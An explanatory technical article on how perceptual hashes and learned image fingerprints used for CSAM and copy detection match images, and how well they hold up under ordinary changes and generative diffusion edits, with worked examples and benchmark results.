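# Do perceptual hashing and content fingerprinting survive generative image transformations?

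## How does a system recognise an image it has seen before?

Perceptual hashing finds copies of a picture by comparing short codes instead of the pictures themselves. A program computes each code, called a perceptual hash, from what the picture looks like, so similar-looking pictures get similar codes. Online platforms rely on this technique to catch child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that has circulated before. They compute the code of each image a user uploads and compare it with a hash list, a database of codes from images that someone has confirmed as harmful. Other lists cover terrorist propaganda and intimate pictures shared without consent. Search engines also use perceptual hashing for reverse image search.

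A fingerprint is a compact description of content used to find copies of it, and a perceptual hash is one kind. The best-known fingerprint for abuse images dates from 2009, when the changes that mattered were resizing, recompression and other small alterations that happen as a file is shared. Generative models now re-create all or part of a photograph on request. How well a fingerprint can still identify the image after that kind of change depends on what it records and discards.

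### Exact copies and similar ones

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, and always turns the same file into the same code. Cryptographic hash functions, such as MD5 and SHA-1, work on the raw bytes and are designed so that even the smallest change to a file produces a very different code. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper from the UK communications regulator, explains that changing a single pixel in an image gives a new code that bears no similarity to the old one.

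A cryptographic hash reliably shows whether two files are identical, but not whether two pictures look the same. Converting a photograph from JPEG to PNG changes its bytes, and therefore the entire hash. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019) explain in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, a report from the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, that an officer has to look again at each copy the software fails to recognise. They conservatively estimate that this happens hundreds of thousands of times a year in Australian law enforcement alone.

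Perceptual hash functions work from the picture as a viewer sees it. Ofcom sorts them into three families. Some divide the picture into squares and record something about each one, some break the picture down into waves, and some pass it through a neural network.

### From picture to code

PDQ, which Facebook published in 2019, and pHash, the older public algorithm it builds on, both belong to the wave family. Both first convert the image to greyscale, replacing each pixel's three colour values with one brightness value. They then smooth the image and shrink it, to 32 by 32 cells in pHash and 64 by 64 in PDQ, according to the documentation of an open implementation on pkg.go.dev. After this stage, a large photograph and a reasonably large thumbnail of it are almost the same.

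Next comes the discrete cosine transform, which is also at the heart of JPEG compression. It rewrites the grid of brightness values as a sum of fixed wave patterns, some broad and some fine, and gives the amount of each pattern in the picture. For a grid of N by N cells with brightness f(x, y), the amount of the pattern with u half-waves across and v half-waves down is

F(u, v) = c(u) c(v) Σ f(x, y) cos[π(2x + 1)u / 2N] cos[π(2y + 1)v / 2N]

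where the sum runs over all the cells, c(0) is √(1/N) and every other c is √(2/N). F(0, 0) stands for the overall brightness. F(1, 0) measures how much lighter the left side is than the right. Large values of u and v belong to fine texture.

The program keeps only the coarse patterns. PDQ keeps a 16 by 16 block of the lowest frequencies, which is 256 amounts out of 4,096, and pHash keeps an 8 by 8 block. Each amount then becomes one bit, 1 if it is above the block's median and 0 otherwise. Some versions of pHash use the average instead. To compare two images, the program counts the positions where their codes differ, called the Hamming distance. If the count is no higher than a chosen threshold, the program reports a match.

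In a simplified 16-bit version, the program has shrunk a picture to a four-by-four grid, light at the top left and dark at the bottom right, and keeps all sixteen values.

| Row | Brightness of the cells | Amounts of the wave patterns | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200, 180, 90, 60 | 380.0, 155.8, −5.0, −15.8 | 1100 |
| 2 | 190, 160, 80, 50 | 134.6, 75.4, −1.9, −19.1 | 1110 |
| 3 | 120, 100, 70, 40 | −25.0, −17.7, 0.0, −3.5 | 0010 |
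| 4 | 60, 50, 40, 30 | −1.6, −9.1, −4.6, 4.6 | 1001 |

The median falls between −1.9 and −3.5, at −2.7, and the code reads 1100 1110 0010 1001. Adding 20 to every cell brightens the picture. A uniform increase has no waves in it, so only the first amount changes, from 380 to 460. That amount was already above the median, which does not move, so the brightened picture gets the same sixteen bits, at distance 0. pHash drops the row and column of the block that hold the overall brightness, so its code would not use the changed amount at all. The other amounts stay the same only if no cell is pushed past the maximum value. Brightening that turns light areas pure white erases differences between cells and changes those amounts too.

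Suppose instead that recompression lowers the −1.9 to slightly below the −3.5. The two amounts swap sides of the median, so one bit changes to 0, another changes to 1, and the distance is 2. Because the median leaves half the bits at 1, differences normally come in pairs. Dalins and colleagues saw this when they changed the format of 225,887 images from police investigations. Nearly 95% kept the same PDQ code, another 5% differed by two bits, and none differed by one.

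### Does changing one pixel defeat hashing?

Changing a single pixel is enough to defeat a cryptographic hash, but generally not a perceptual one. When a program shrinks a twelve-megapixel photograph to 64 by 64 cells, each cell averages about 2,900 pixels. Turning one of those pixels from black to white moves the average by less than a tenth of one grey level, on a scale of 255. The transform spreads that shift over thousands of coefficients, and the hash records only whether each of the coarse ones is above or below the median. A coefficient at the median could switch sides, but PDQ at its usual setting accepts up to 30 differing bits as a match. The format changes in the Australian test rewrote the files from end to end, and 99.96% of them still matched.

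The confusion is understandable, since both techniques are called hashing and some lists use both. When Ofcom wrote, StopNCII, a British-run list for victims of intimate image abuse, held PDQ codes for images and MD5 codes for videos, so the one-pixel claim was correct for those videos. Some explainers add to the confusion. In one, the campaign group Fight the New Drug writes that Apple's perceptual hash gives one code to "the same photo, or identical copies of it", which is no more than a cryptographic hash would do. The sample code in that explainer has 40 hexadecimal digits, the length of a SHA-1 code.

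Changing a random pixel does not defeat a perceptual hash, but that does not make these hashes hard to defeat deliberately. Researchers have found serious weaknesses in them.

### PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash

Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA in 2009 to detect CSAM. *Do You See What I See?* (Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó, 2021), a report for the US nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, described it as the most widespread perceptual method for that purpose. The program converts an image to greyscale, resizes it to 400 by 400 pixels, applies a filter, divides the result into square blocks and takes measurements from each block, which Ofcom describes as the approximate strength of the edges there. The resulting code is a string of 144 one-byte numbers, and two codes match if the distance between them is small enough. Microsoft licenses PhotoDNA to technology companies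 and law enforcement but has never published the algorithm. Interpol's international database of abuse images uses it.

Facebook, now Meta, began work on PDQ around 2015 and released the code openly in 2019. PDQ produces a 256-bit hash, written as 64 hexadecimal characters, along with a quality score that flags images so uniform (a blank wall, for example) that they would match unrelated images by accident. The Australian testers used a threshold of 30 differing bits, while the specification sets it at 31. Unlike PhotoDNA, PDQ is open for anyone to use and study, which affects how much outsiders have been able to learn about each.

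Apple announced NeuralHash in August 2021 as part of a plan for client-side scanning, in which users' own devices would check photographs being uploaded to iCloud. It shelved the plan after strong privacy objections and abandoned it in December 2022. NeuralHash uses a neural network to turn an image into a list of numbers, then reduces that list to a 96-bit code. Caudill (2021) points out in a blog post that NeuralHash is meant to give an altered copy the same code as the original, whereas PhotoDNA gives it a similar one. Apple needed identical codes because its cryptography, which hid the results from both the phone and the server, tested codes for equality, so a single differing bit meant no match.

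### Learned fingerprints

NeuralHash is a learned fingerprint, meaning that a neural network produces it. Training determines what information the network keeps from a picture, whereas engineers chose this in advance for PDQ. Developers train the network on many images and altered versions of them, adjusting it until an image and its altered versions produce nearly the same output and unrelated images produce different ones. The fingerprint becomes good at ignoring the kinds of alterations included in training.

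The output is usually a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Programs commonly compare two vectors using cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and falls towards 0 when they have little in common.

Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, used both kinds of fingerprint to remove duplicates from a collection of over a hundred million images. They first ran pHash, which removed copies that differed only in compression or scale. No pHash threshold could separate flipped, cropped or recoloured copies from unrelated images, because their distances overlapped. For these copies they used SSCD, a learned copy detector with vectors of 512 numbers, and removed another 5.2 million images by treating any pair with a similarity above 0.75 as duplicates. When they inspected samples by eye, pairs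 above this threshold were consistently altered copies, while pairs below it were related but distinct, such as different frames from one series.

One drawback of vectors is that they take more storage. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026), a benchmark of 35 fingerprinting methods for images, audio and video, lists 256 bits per image for PDQ and 16,384 for the 512-number version of SSCD. One way to shorten a vector is to draw a set of random planes through the space of vectors and record, with one bit per plane, which side the image's vector lies on. The benchmark did this with 256 planes and got a code the same size as PDQ's, but it detected matches somewhat less well than the full vector. NeuralHash uses the same kind of step to produce its 96 bits.

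Systems also differ in what they count as similar. General-purpose image networks such as DINOv2 and CLIP, which some teams use as fingerprints, respond to what a picture shows. This helps when an edit has rearranged the picture, but Kazempourradi and colleagues note that it risks matching two separate photographs of the same object. A copy detector has to treat those as different pictures.

### Misses and false matches

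A matching system compares the fingerprint h(s) of an uploaded image s with the fingerprints of known images, which are stored in a hash list D. It reports a match if any fingerprint h′ in D satisfies d(h(s), h′) ≤ ε, where d is the distance between fingerprints and ε is the threshold. A miss occurs when the system fails to match an altered copy of a known image, and a false match occurs when it matches an unrelated image to a known one. Raising ε reduces misses but increases false matches.

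Loosening the match threshold catches more altered copies but also falsely matches more unrelated images. A looser threshold is a larger number for PDQ, which counts differences, and a smaller one for cosine similarity. To catch copies with heavier edits, the Australian team would have had to store extra codes for each image and raise PDQ's threshold from 30 to nearly 60, and they warned that this would increase false matches. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, a study that tested Microsoft's algorithm on 160,000 images, does not recommend a value and leaves the decision to whoever runs the system. That seems right, because a platform can tolerate some false matches if a moderator looks at every match, but should not if it closes accounts automatically.

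Many unrelated photographs share a layout, such as a bright sky over dark ground or a face against a plain wall, so their PDQ codes are closer together than random codes would be. Two random 256-bit codes would differ in about 128 places, with a standard deviation of 8. A distance of 30 would be more than twelve standard deviations below that average, so it would almost never occur by chance. In the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, the scores of altered copies and the best scores of unrelated images met near the threshold under the perceptual hashes, whereas learned fingerprints kept them well apart.

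A longer list makes this harder. If a single comparison between unrelated images produces a false match with probability p, then checking one innocent upload against N entries produces Np false matches on average. The benchmark used images that were never on its list to set thresholds for a target p of one in ten million. With its 98,985 entries, that means about one false match per hundred innocent images. With five million entries, the same p would give about one for every two, so an operator of a large list needs a much stricter threshold and will miss more true matches as a result. Short codes cannot always provide a strict enough threshold. For the 64-bit version of pHash, even requiring identical codes let through too many unrelated pairs to reach a p of one in a hundred million.

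Apple guarded against false matches by requiring multiple matching images in an account before its servers could decrypt anything. In its security review of the plan, Apple (2021) reported three false matches when it compared 100 million ordinary photographs with codes from the US clearinghouse's list. (That is a rate per photograph against the whole list, so it is not comparable with p above.) The company then assumed a much higher rate, one in a million, and set the requirement at about 30 matching images. It calculated that this kept the chance of wrongly flagging a given account below one in a trillion. Apple's documents call the required number of matches the "match threshold", which is unrelated to how similar two images must be.

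### How an image gets on to a hash list

Someone first has to find the image and judge it. The Dutch list, run by the child-protection organisation EOKM, uses pictures that the public reports to its hotline and material from the national police. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse, held more than five million codes in 2021 after adding 1.4 million that year, and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had just over a million. With StopNCII, adults compute the codes of their own pictures on their own devices and submit only the codes, and moderators at the participating platforms review any matches. Member companies each nominate entries for the shared list of terrorist content, and Shenkman and colleagues caution that the companies' standards may vary.

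A platform that receives such a list usually cannot check whether each entry belongs there. According to Apple's review, NCMEC is the only non-governmental organisation in the United States that may legally possess CSAM, so a company gets the codes but not the pictures. Apple proposed to accept only codes that two child-safety organisations under different governments had supplied independently, and to have a person look at each match before reporting anyone.

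Codes from different algorithms cannot be compared, so a list of PhotoDNA codes cannot be converted into learned fingerprints unless someone still has the original images and may lawfully process them. Ofcom knew of no way to migrate a list, and thought an operator changing algorithms would probably have to start again.

A matching system can only compare an upload with the images on its list. A failed match shows that no entry is close enough, not that the picture is harmless. Judging unseen material requires a classifier, which estimates from its training what a picture contains. NeuralHash could not do this, and Apple stressed that it had not trained the network on abuse images at all. Matching also does not identify people or objects. Ofcom explains that two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photographs of different hamburgers might.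 A new photograph of a person who appears in a known image is therefore new to the system, unless the pose, lighting and background nearly repeat those of the known image. An image that a generative model has made from a known one is neither clearly known nor clearly new, because it derives from an entry on the list but some or all of its pixels are new.

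## What does a generative model change in an image, and what does it leave?

Many current image editors are diffusion models, neural networks that make a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. Developers train one by adding noise to real pictures and adjusting the network until it can estimate the originals. The trained model can turn pure noise into a new picture. It can also work from a photograph, and how much of the photograph remains depends on how the editor uses it.

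### Partial noising and reconstruction

The simplest method is to add noise to the photograph, stop before the picture has disappeared, and have the model remove the noise. Wherever the noise has wiped out detail, the model fills in plausible detail. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with crude paintings. From a few flat strokes of colour, the model produced a realistic bedroom with the colours in roughly the same places. More noise made the results more realistic but less faithful to the painting. At the highest noise level, the model produced a picture unrelated to the input.

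Structure outlasts detail for a reason that Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, set out mathematically. A partly noised picture is a weighted sum of the original x₀ and random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The weight ᾱ_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise takes over. The picture can again be written as a sum of wave patterns, much as in a PDQ hash. If the amount of pattern i varies from picture to picture with variance C_i, its signal-to-noise ratio is

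SNR_i = ᾱ_t C_i / (1 − ᾱ_t)

The noise is equally strong in every pattern, but in photographs C_i is orders of magnitude larger for broad patterns than for fine ones. When ᾱ_t is one half, the signal-to-noise ratio equals C_i, so a broad pattern with a variance of 100 still stands out clearly, while a fine one with a variance of 0.01 is buried in noise. Edges and texture therefore disappear first, and large shapes and overall colour disappear last. The model reconstructs the image in the opposite order, forming the broad patterns first and then generating details to fit them.

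Perceptual hashes such as PDQ benefit from that order because they record only the broad patterns. Many editors add the noise to a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, rather than to the pixels, but *Dynamic Frequency Modulation for Controllable Text-driven Image Generation* (2026) describes the same coarse-to-fine order in latents.

A text instruction usually guides the reconstruction. At each step, the network's estimate of the clean picture depends on both the text and the noisy image, so the same half-erased shape can become a cat or a dog. Another picture can also guide the reconstruction.

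Some newer editors use the source picture only as guidance. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes an editor from Black Forest Labs in which the new picture starts as noise and the network receives the source alongside it. The company trained the network on millions of examples, each with a source, an instruction and a result, from which it learned what to carry over. The layout therefore persists only as far as the training and the instruction lead the network to reproduce it. Without a source picture, the same network makes an image from the text alone.

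### Four kinds of change

The survey *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024) sorts edits by whether the user wants to change the content, style or structure. For matching, it is more useful to sort them by what remains of the original. An edit can preserve any of the coarse layout of light and dark, the recognisable content (a kitchen, a dog, two people at a table), and a person's identity, and different fingerprints depend on different features.

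| Change | Coarse layout | Recognisable content | Identity of the person | What could still match in principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repainting one region | Kept outside the region | Kept outside the region | Usually kept if the face is outside the region | A perceptual hash or a learned copy detector |
| Re-rendering the whole picture in a similar layout | Mostly kept | Often kept, sometimes replaced | Uncertain | A perceptual hash, if light and dark stay in place; a learned copy detector, if its training covered such changes |
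| Making a new scene with the same person | Lost | The person, but not the setting | Kept, more or less closely | A fingerprint of the face, but not one of the picture |
| Making a wholly synthetic image | No source | No source | No source | Nothing, unless the new image is itself on a list |

**Repainting one region** of an image often changes the rest too. If the rest stayed the same, this should be the easiest change for a fingerprint to withstand. In *ConserveEdit*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave an open editor 1,053 requests for local changes, each with a hand-drawn outline of the area to be altered. Pixel agreement outside the outline averaged 12.1 decibels, a typical error of about a quarter of the full brightness range. On a subset of the requests, run at the larger image size the editor is designed for, agreement rose to 22.3 decibels, an error of about 8%. When the team pasted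 only the outlined area of the edited image into the original, every pixel beyond that area and a narrow margin around it stayed exactly the same.

A request for a local change can therefore produce either a repaint or a full re-rendering, depending on whether the software pastes the result back. Pasting does not always protect nearby faces or text. When software drew the outline next to a face or some text, the edit altered that face or text 48% of the time.

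**Re-rendering** replaces every pixel but keeps the composition. *Plug-and-Play Diffusion Features for Text-Driven Image-to-Image Translation* (2022) describes a method that inserts the model's internal features from a guide picture while the model generates a new image. This method can turn a rough drawing into a realistic image with everything in the same place. Other methods extract the edges, depth or pose from a picture and generate a new image that matches them.

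A perceptual hash could match a picture whose fine detail the model has redrawn, because the hash discards that detail. A person's identity is less likely to survive. For example, a small face in a wide shot consists almost entirely of fine detail, so the model may replace it with one that fits the layout but matches no real person. *SR-Edit* (2026) lists loss of identity among the unintended changes that image editors make outside the area a user asked to alter.

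Repeated edits can erode even an image's layout. In *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told image-editing models to change nothing and fed each output back in, for ten rounds. Errors built up mainly in the low frequencies, which carry tone, style and overall structure. One faithful re-rendering is therefore weak evidence that an image will still be faithful after several.

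**Putting the same person in a new scene** keeps their identity but changes the layout. Batifol and colleagues treat this as a separate ability from local editing. In one of their examples, the editor removes an object from a woman's face, moves her to a street in Freiburg, and then makes it snow. To check whether people still looked like themselves, the team compared face embeddings, which are vectors from a network trained for face recognition. Used as a fingerprint, a face embedding could link the street scene to the first photograph, but it would also link any two ordinary photographs of the same woman. *MIEScore* (2026), an evaluation of recent editors, still found identity drift in tasks such as changing a pose.

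General-purpose image networks such as CLIP might also score the two scenes as related, but they would do the same for many pictures of other women outdoors.

**A wholly synthetic image** has no source picture. It may show the same kind of subject as a known image, but any match between them would be accidental. Once its fingerprint is on a list, the system can detect copies of it.

The boundaries between these cases are not sharp. Batifol and colleagues count replacing the background behind a person as local editing, although most of the pixels may be new. The image's perceptual hash may barely change if the person fills most of the frame, but if the person is a small figure in a landscape, the result is closer to a new scene.

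### The 16-bit code after an edit

The table shows the difference by applying the simplified 16-bit hash from the previous section to three altered versions of the same grid, chosen for illustration.

| Picture | Brightness of the cells, row by row | Code | Bits changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200, 180, 90, 60; 190, 160, 80, 50; 120, 100, 70, 40; 60, 50, 40, 30 | 1100 1110 0010 1001 | – |
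| One region repainted | As the original, but the last cell is 50 instead of 30 | 1110 1100 0010 1001 | 2 |
| Whole picture re-rendered | 205, 170, 100, 55; 180, 165, 75, 60; 125, 95, 60, 45; 55, 55, 45, 25 | 1100 1110 0001 0011 | 4 |
| New scene | 210, 220, 215, 205; 190, 90, 100, 200; 150, 70, 80, 160; 120, 110, 115, 130 | 1010 1100 1100 1100 | 8 |

In the repainted picture, a slightly paler object has replaced a dark one in the bottom right corner. The change affects only one cell, but it slightly raises or lowers the values of all sixteen wave patterns. Only two of those values cross the median. Because the hash records brightness, replacing the old object with any equally dark one would have left the code unchanged.

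Re-rendering changes all sixteen cells and flips four bits. Every bit that flipped in these two pictures belongs to a pattern whose amount started within 3 of the median. The strong patterns, such as the fall in brightness from left to right, remain far above the median.

The new scene has a bright sky and a dark figure in the middle. Its left and right sides are almost equally bright, so the bit for that strong left-to-right pattern flips too, along with seven others. Half the code has changed, about as much as with an unrelated picture. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, explain that each bit should have an even chance of matching between two unrelated images. They compared a million photographs from Flickr with 50 others each, and for almost every hash they tested, the average distance was close to half the bits. PDQ's distances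 clustered especially tightly around that value.

To match the new scene, an operator would have to raise PDQ's threshold from about 30 bits to about 128, which would also match roughly half of all unrelated images. No threshold can separate the new scene from unrelated images, because the hash no longer contains anything that connects it to the original picture.

### What should count as surviving?

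A fingerprint survives a generative transformation if the result is still a version of the known image and the system still matches it at a threshold that keeps false matches tolerable. The result is a version if a viewer seeing the two side by side would recognise it as an altered copy of the known image rather than a different picture of the same subject.

This is close to how the technology is defined. Kazempourradi and colleagues report that C2PA, a technical standard for recording where media came from, defines a fingerprint as something that identifies content "or near duplicates of it". McKeown and Buchanan say a perceptual hash should ideally tolerate added or removed objects to some degree, which covers many local repaints. A different photograph of the same thing should not match, as in Ofcom's hamburger example. The survey *Digital Fingerprinting on Multimedia* (2024) makes this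 a general requirement, called discrimination, that files with different content should get clearly different hashes.

It is therefore reasonable to expect a fingerprint to match when a model has repainted one region of a picture or re-rendered it in a similar layout. A miss in these cases is a failure, though it may be understandable when the repainted region is large. When the model has made a new scene, the original picture's fingerprint should not match it, because a match would violate the discrimination requirement. An image generated from text alone has no original to match. An image from a model adapted to a person's likeness using several photographs also has no original in any useful sense, since no single photograph is its source.

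*EditTrack* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition, counting an image as an edited version of another if some editing model and some instruction would turn the one into the other. This includes a new scene made from a known photograph, which matters because the person in the photograph is harmed again, however little of the composition remains. But the definition depends on an image's history, and a fingerprint records only its appearance. The *EditTrack* method needs both images and re-edits each of them with every candidate model before deciding. A platform checking an upload against millions of short codes doesn't have the original images or enough time to do this.

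The narrower definition also affects how to read test results. A miss rate that pools local repaints with new scenes depends mostly on how many of each the testers included, so it is a poor measure of the fingerprint. Sorting images by the instruction given to the editor leaves the same problem, because the editor can re-render the whole picture when asked to change one object. Testers need to sort the images by comparing each source with its output.

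## How well does matching hold up under ordinary changes?

Images change as they circulate, even when nobody is trying to disguise them. Messaging apps recompress them, websites shrink them, and users crop them or add captions. Fingerprints miss some of these copies, so we need to know how often a fingerprint fails on them before we can judge whether it does worse on generative edits.

### A million photographs from Flickr

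In 2023 McKeown and Buchanan published a test of six hashes, including PDQ, pHash and NeuralHash, on a million photographs from Flickr. They had to leave out PhotoDNA because Microsoft controls access to it. They picked 250,000 photographs at random and made seven variants of each: heavily compressed, enlarged, reduced to a Windows thumbnail, visibly watermarked, cropped, bordered and mirrored. They then measured the distance between each variant's code and the original's, and compared these distances with those between unrelated photographs.

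The table gives the average share of bits that differed.

| Compared with the original | PDQ | pHash | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily compressed copy | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Enlarged copy | 2% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Windows thumbnail | 7% | 2% | 8% |
| Copy with a visible watermark | 10% | 12% | 6% |
| Cropped, bordered and mirrored copies | 33–50% | 17–49% | 6–28% |
| Unrelated photograph | 50% | 49% | 50% |

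PDQ's usual threshold of 31 bits is about 12% of its code, so compressed and resized copies normally match by a wide margin. Cropping, borders and mirroring share a row in the table because all three move light and dark areas to different places in the frame. Their distances overlap with those between unrelated photographs. At the top of the range, a copy's PDQ and pHash codes were no more similar to its original's than to a random picture's.

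Even with a looser threshold of about 100 bits, PDQ would miss roughly half the copies in one of these three groups and nearly all of those in another. It would also match about one unrelated pair in a thousand, if the distances between unrelated photographs follow a bell curve with the average and spread that McKeown and Buchanan measured. On a list of five million entries, each upload would then produce thousands of false matches.

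Some copies also did much worse than the average. For almost every combination of hash and variant, at least one copy was very far from its original. Even among the compressed copies, the worst PDQ result differed from the original in 45% of the bits.

NeuralHash, the only learned fingerprint of the six, held up best overall, and its codes changed little on average. But Apple's planned system required identical codes for a match. Only 49% of the compressed copies, 74% of the enlarged ones and 1% of the thumbnails had exactly the same NeuralHash code as the original, so Apple's rule would have missed many copies that nobody had tried to hide.

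A hash can also do well on altered copies because it is bad at telling pictures apart. Wavehash gave 98% of the enlarged copies the same code as their originals, but it also gave a single code to 5,527 different photographs. Colourhash, which records the distribution of colours, assigned more than 60,000 photographs to only three codes. Adding the same border to unrelated photographs had a similar but milder effect. Under Blockhash, which records the brightness of blocks, the average distance between their codes fell from 49% to 33%. A shared frame or template can therefore cause false matches as well as misses.

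### PhotoDNA and cropping

Martin Steinebach of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT had access to PhotoDNA. For *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, he compressed, resized and cropped 2,000 pictures from a set that shows a group of cheerleaders in similar poses. PhotoDNA has no official threshold for a match, so he reported results for a range of them. At a maximum distance of 75, 75.8% of lightly compressed copies and 75.3% of heavily compressed copies matched. At a maximum of 100, 90.6% of lightly compressed copies matched. The match rate therefore depended much more on the threshold than on the degree of compression. Cropped copies needed looser thresholds than compressed ones, especially when more of the picture was missing.

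PhotoDNA's edge measurements and PDQ's wave patterns both depend on where things are in the picture, so cropping makes both less reliable. In a small test in *ReuScope* (2026), an audit of duplicates in a medical image collection, nearly all compressed copies of 50 frames still matched, but none of the cropped copies did.

It is debatable whether cropping counts as an ordinary change. Dalins and colleagues found that PDQ matched resized and converted images almost perfectly but did much worse on rotated and cropped ones. They proposed treating rotation and cropping as adversarial changes, made to defeat detection. That seems too broad for cropping, since people routinely crop pictures to fit a screen or a profile. Kazempourradi and colleagues included cropping, along with shrinking and recompression, when they simulated a picture's passage through social media.

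### The October 2026 benchmark

In a benchmark published in October 2026, Kazempourradi and colleagues ran the same test on 21 image fingerprints. Thirteen were perceptual hashes, including PDQ and pHash. Four came from general-purpose image networks such as DINOv2 and CLIP. The other four came from networks trained to detect copies, including SSCD and the winner of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge, a public copy-detection contest. The team left out PhotoDNA and NeuralHash for licensing reasons.

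The pictures were product photographs from an online marketplace. The team made a list of 5,000 originals and 100,000 photographs of other products, then removed 6,015 near-copies, which left 98,985 entries. They altered 2,000 of the originals in 35 ways. Together with the untouched versions, this gave 72,000 images that ought to match. The alterations included compression, rescaling, changes of colour and brightness, blur, noise, cropping, rotation and overlays such as captions. Two combined several changes, to imitate a trip through social media and the effect of photographing a picture again. (Other parts of the benchmark covered partial edits, deliberate attacks and watermarks.)

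To set the thresholds, the team made the same 36 versions of photographs that were not on the list. They used 769 of these photographs to find the threshold at which each fingerprint produced one false match per ten million comparisons, and another 745 to check it. Using the same false-match rate for every method meant that none could score well because of a looser threshold. An altered copy counted as found only if its own original was the closest entry on the list and the similarity passed the threshold.

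| Fingerprint | Type | Original was the closest entry | Found at the strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 challenge winner | Copy detector | 91.9% | 75.5% |
| SSCD, smaller version | Copy detector | 92.9% | 71.2% |
| DINOv2-B | General-purpose network | 87.2% | 65.0% |
| PDQ, also trying flips and quarter turns | Perceptual hash | 62.3% | 54.6% |
| DINOv2-S, shortened to 256 bits | General-purpose network | 83.2% | 51.9% |
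| PDQ | Perceptual hash | 57.9% | 49.5% |

Every method matched images almost perfectly after compression, rescaling and changes of colour or brightness, although noise made some of the hashes less reliable. The methods differed more on geometric changes. The learned fingerprints still matched most cropped copies, while the perceptual hashes generally failed on crops and rotations.

Checking all eight flipped and rotated versions of an upload raised PDQ's result by five percentage points at the same false-match rate. Dalins and colleagues had expected the extra codes for these versions to need a much looser threshold, but the benchmark suggests they can help at a strict one, at least for exact flips and quarter turns.

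Every method did worst on overlays, especially when the known image was only part of a larger picture. A single fingerprint covers the whole frame, including everything around the known image.

These percentages depend heavily on the mix of tests. About half of the 35 changes altered the geometry or added an overlay, and each change counted equally. PDQ's match rate on a real platform could therefore differ from its 49.5% here. It should find nearly all copies if most differ only in size and compression, but will find far fewer if most have new framing or captions. Neither the benchmark nor the Flickr study measured how common each change is in practice.

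The table also shows two reasons for missed copies. For 42% of the altered copies, PDQ ranked some other product above the true original. Changing the threshold can't fix these misses, because the code has lost too much of what linked the copy to its source. DINOv2-B ranked the wrong product first for only 13% of copies, but for another 22% it ranked the right original first and the match failed the threshold. When shortened to the size of a PDQ hash, the DINOv2 code ranked the right original first far more often than PDQ did, but it found only slightly more copies at the strict threshold. Learned fingerprints would therefore gain more than PDQ if an operator could safely relax the threshold, for example by having a person check each match.

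The copy detectors' lead varies with the test images. On part of the dataset from the 2021 challenge, the team scored each method on how well it ranked true pairs above false ones, with 1 as a perfect score. The challenge winner got 0.917 and the smaller DINOv2 network 0.444. On the product photographs, the gap was much narrower, 0.815 against 0.703. The challenge images were altered with the same software as the copy detectors' training images, so published results on that dataset overstate their advantage on other images. The strongest detectors were trained on data with a non-commercial licence, so companies cannot simply adopt them. Of the methods open to commercial use, DINOv2-B found the most copies.

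### False matches on a long list

If a list has N entries and each comparison has a false-match rate of p, an innocent upload produces Np false matches on average, even when the comparisons are not independent. When Np is below 1, it is also an upper limit on the chance of at least one false match.

The benchmark allows a rough check of the formula. The team's 745 held-back photographs gave 26,820 innocent queries. With 98,985 entries and p at one in ten million, the formula predicts about 265 false matches in total. The team counted 267 queries with a false match for PDQ and 180 for the smaller DINOv2 network. The DINOv2 count can be lower than the prediction because a query that matches several entries is counted only once.

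The expected number of false matches per query grows quickly with the list.

| Entries on the list | p = 1 in 10 million | p = 1 in 100 million | p = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98,985 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10 million | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

With ten million entries in the database, keeping the chance of a false match to 1% per query requires a false-match rate of about one in a billion comparisons. The benchmark was too small to test this rate. Its threshold-setting images produced 2.7 billion comparisons, so the team would expect fewer than three false matches, and they required at least five to report a result. The strictest rate they could report was one in a hundred million. Tightening the threshold to that rate reduced SSCD's detection from 71.2% to 69.7% and the smaller DINOv2 network's from 61.2% to 57.1%. How much further detection would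 fall at one in a billion is unknown.

Even a false-match rate of 1% per query is high for a busy platform. A platform that checks ten million images a day would falsely match up to 100,000 innocent images daily. Reducing that to 100 a day, still with ten million database entries, requires a rate of one in a trillion per comparison. The US clearinghouse NCMEC has claimed a rate below one in a trillion for PhotoDNA, with a miss rate under 2%. Steinebach advises caution because the false-match figure may combine test results with mathematical assumptions. That caution is justified because, if the figure refers to single comparisons, a direct test would need five trillion of them to expect five false matches, about 1,800 times the number used to set the benchmark's thresholds.

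### Near-copies

Most false matches come from pictures that are nearly the same but aren't copies of one file, rather than from chance resemblance. Large collections contain many such pictures. For example, shops photograph the same model in five colours, and photographers take several shots of one pose.

In *A-Tag* (2026), a proposal for attaching cryptographic tags to files, only eight of about 20 million pairs of supposedly different images had codes within 30 bits of each other, and all eight were duplicates or near-duplicates. Without those pairs, the smallest distances were around 80 to 100 bits. The Flickr study probably contained such pairs too, because McKeown and Buchanan had removed only byte-for-byte identical files. Their closest "unrelated" pair under PDQ differed by 10 bits, which is 14 standard deviations below the average distance.

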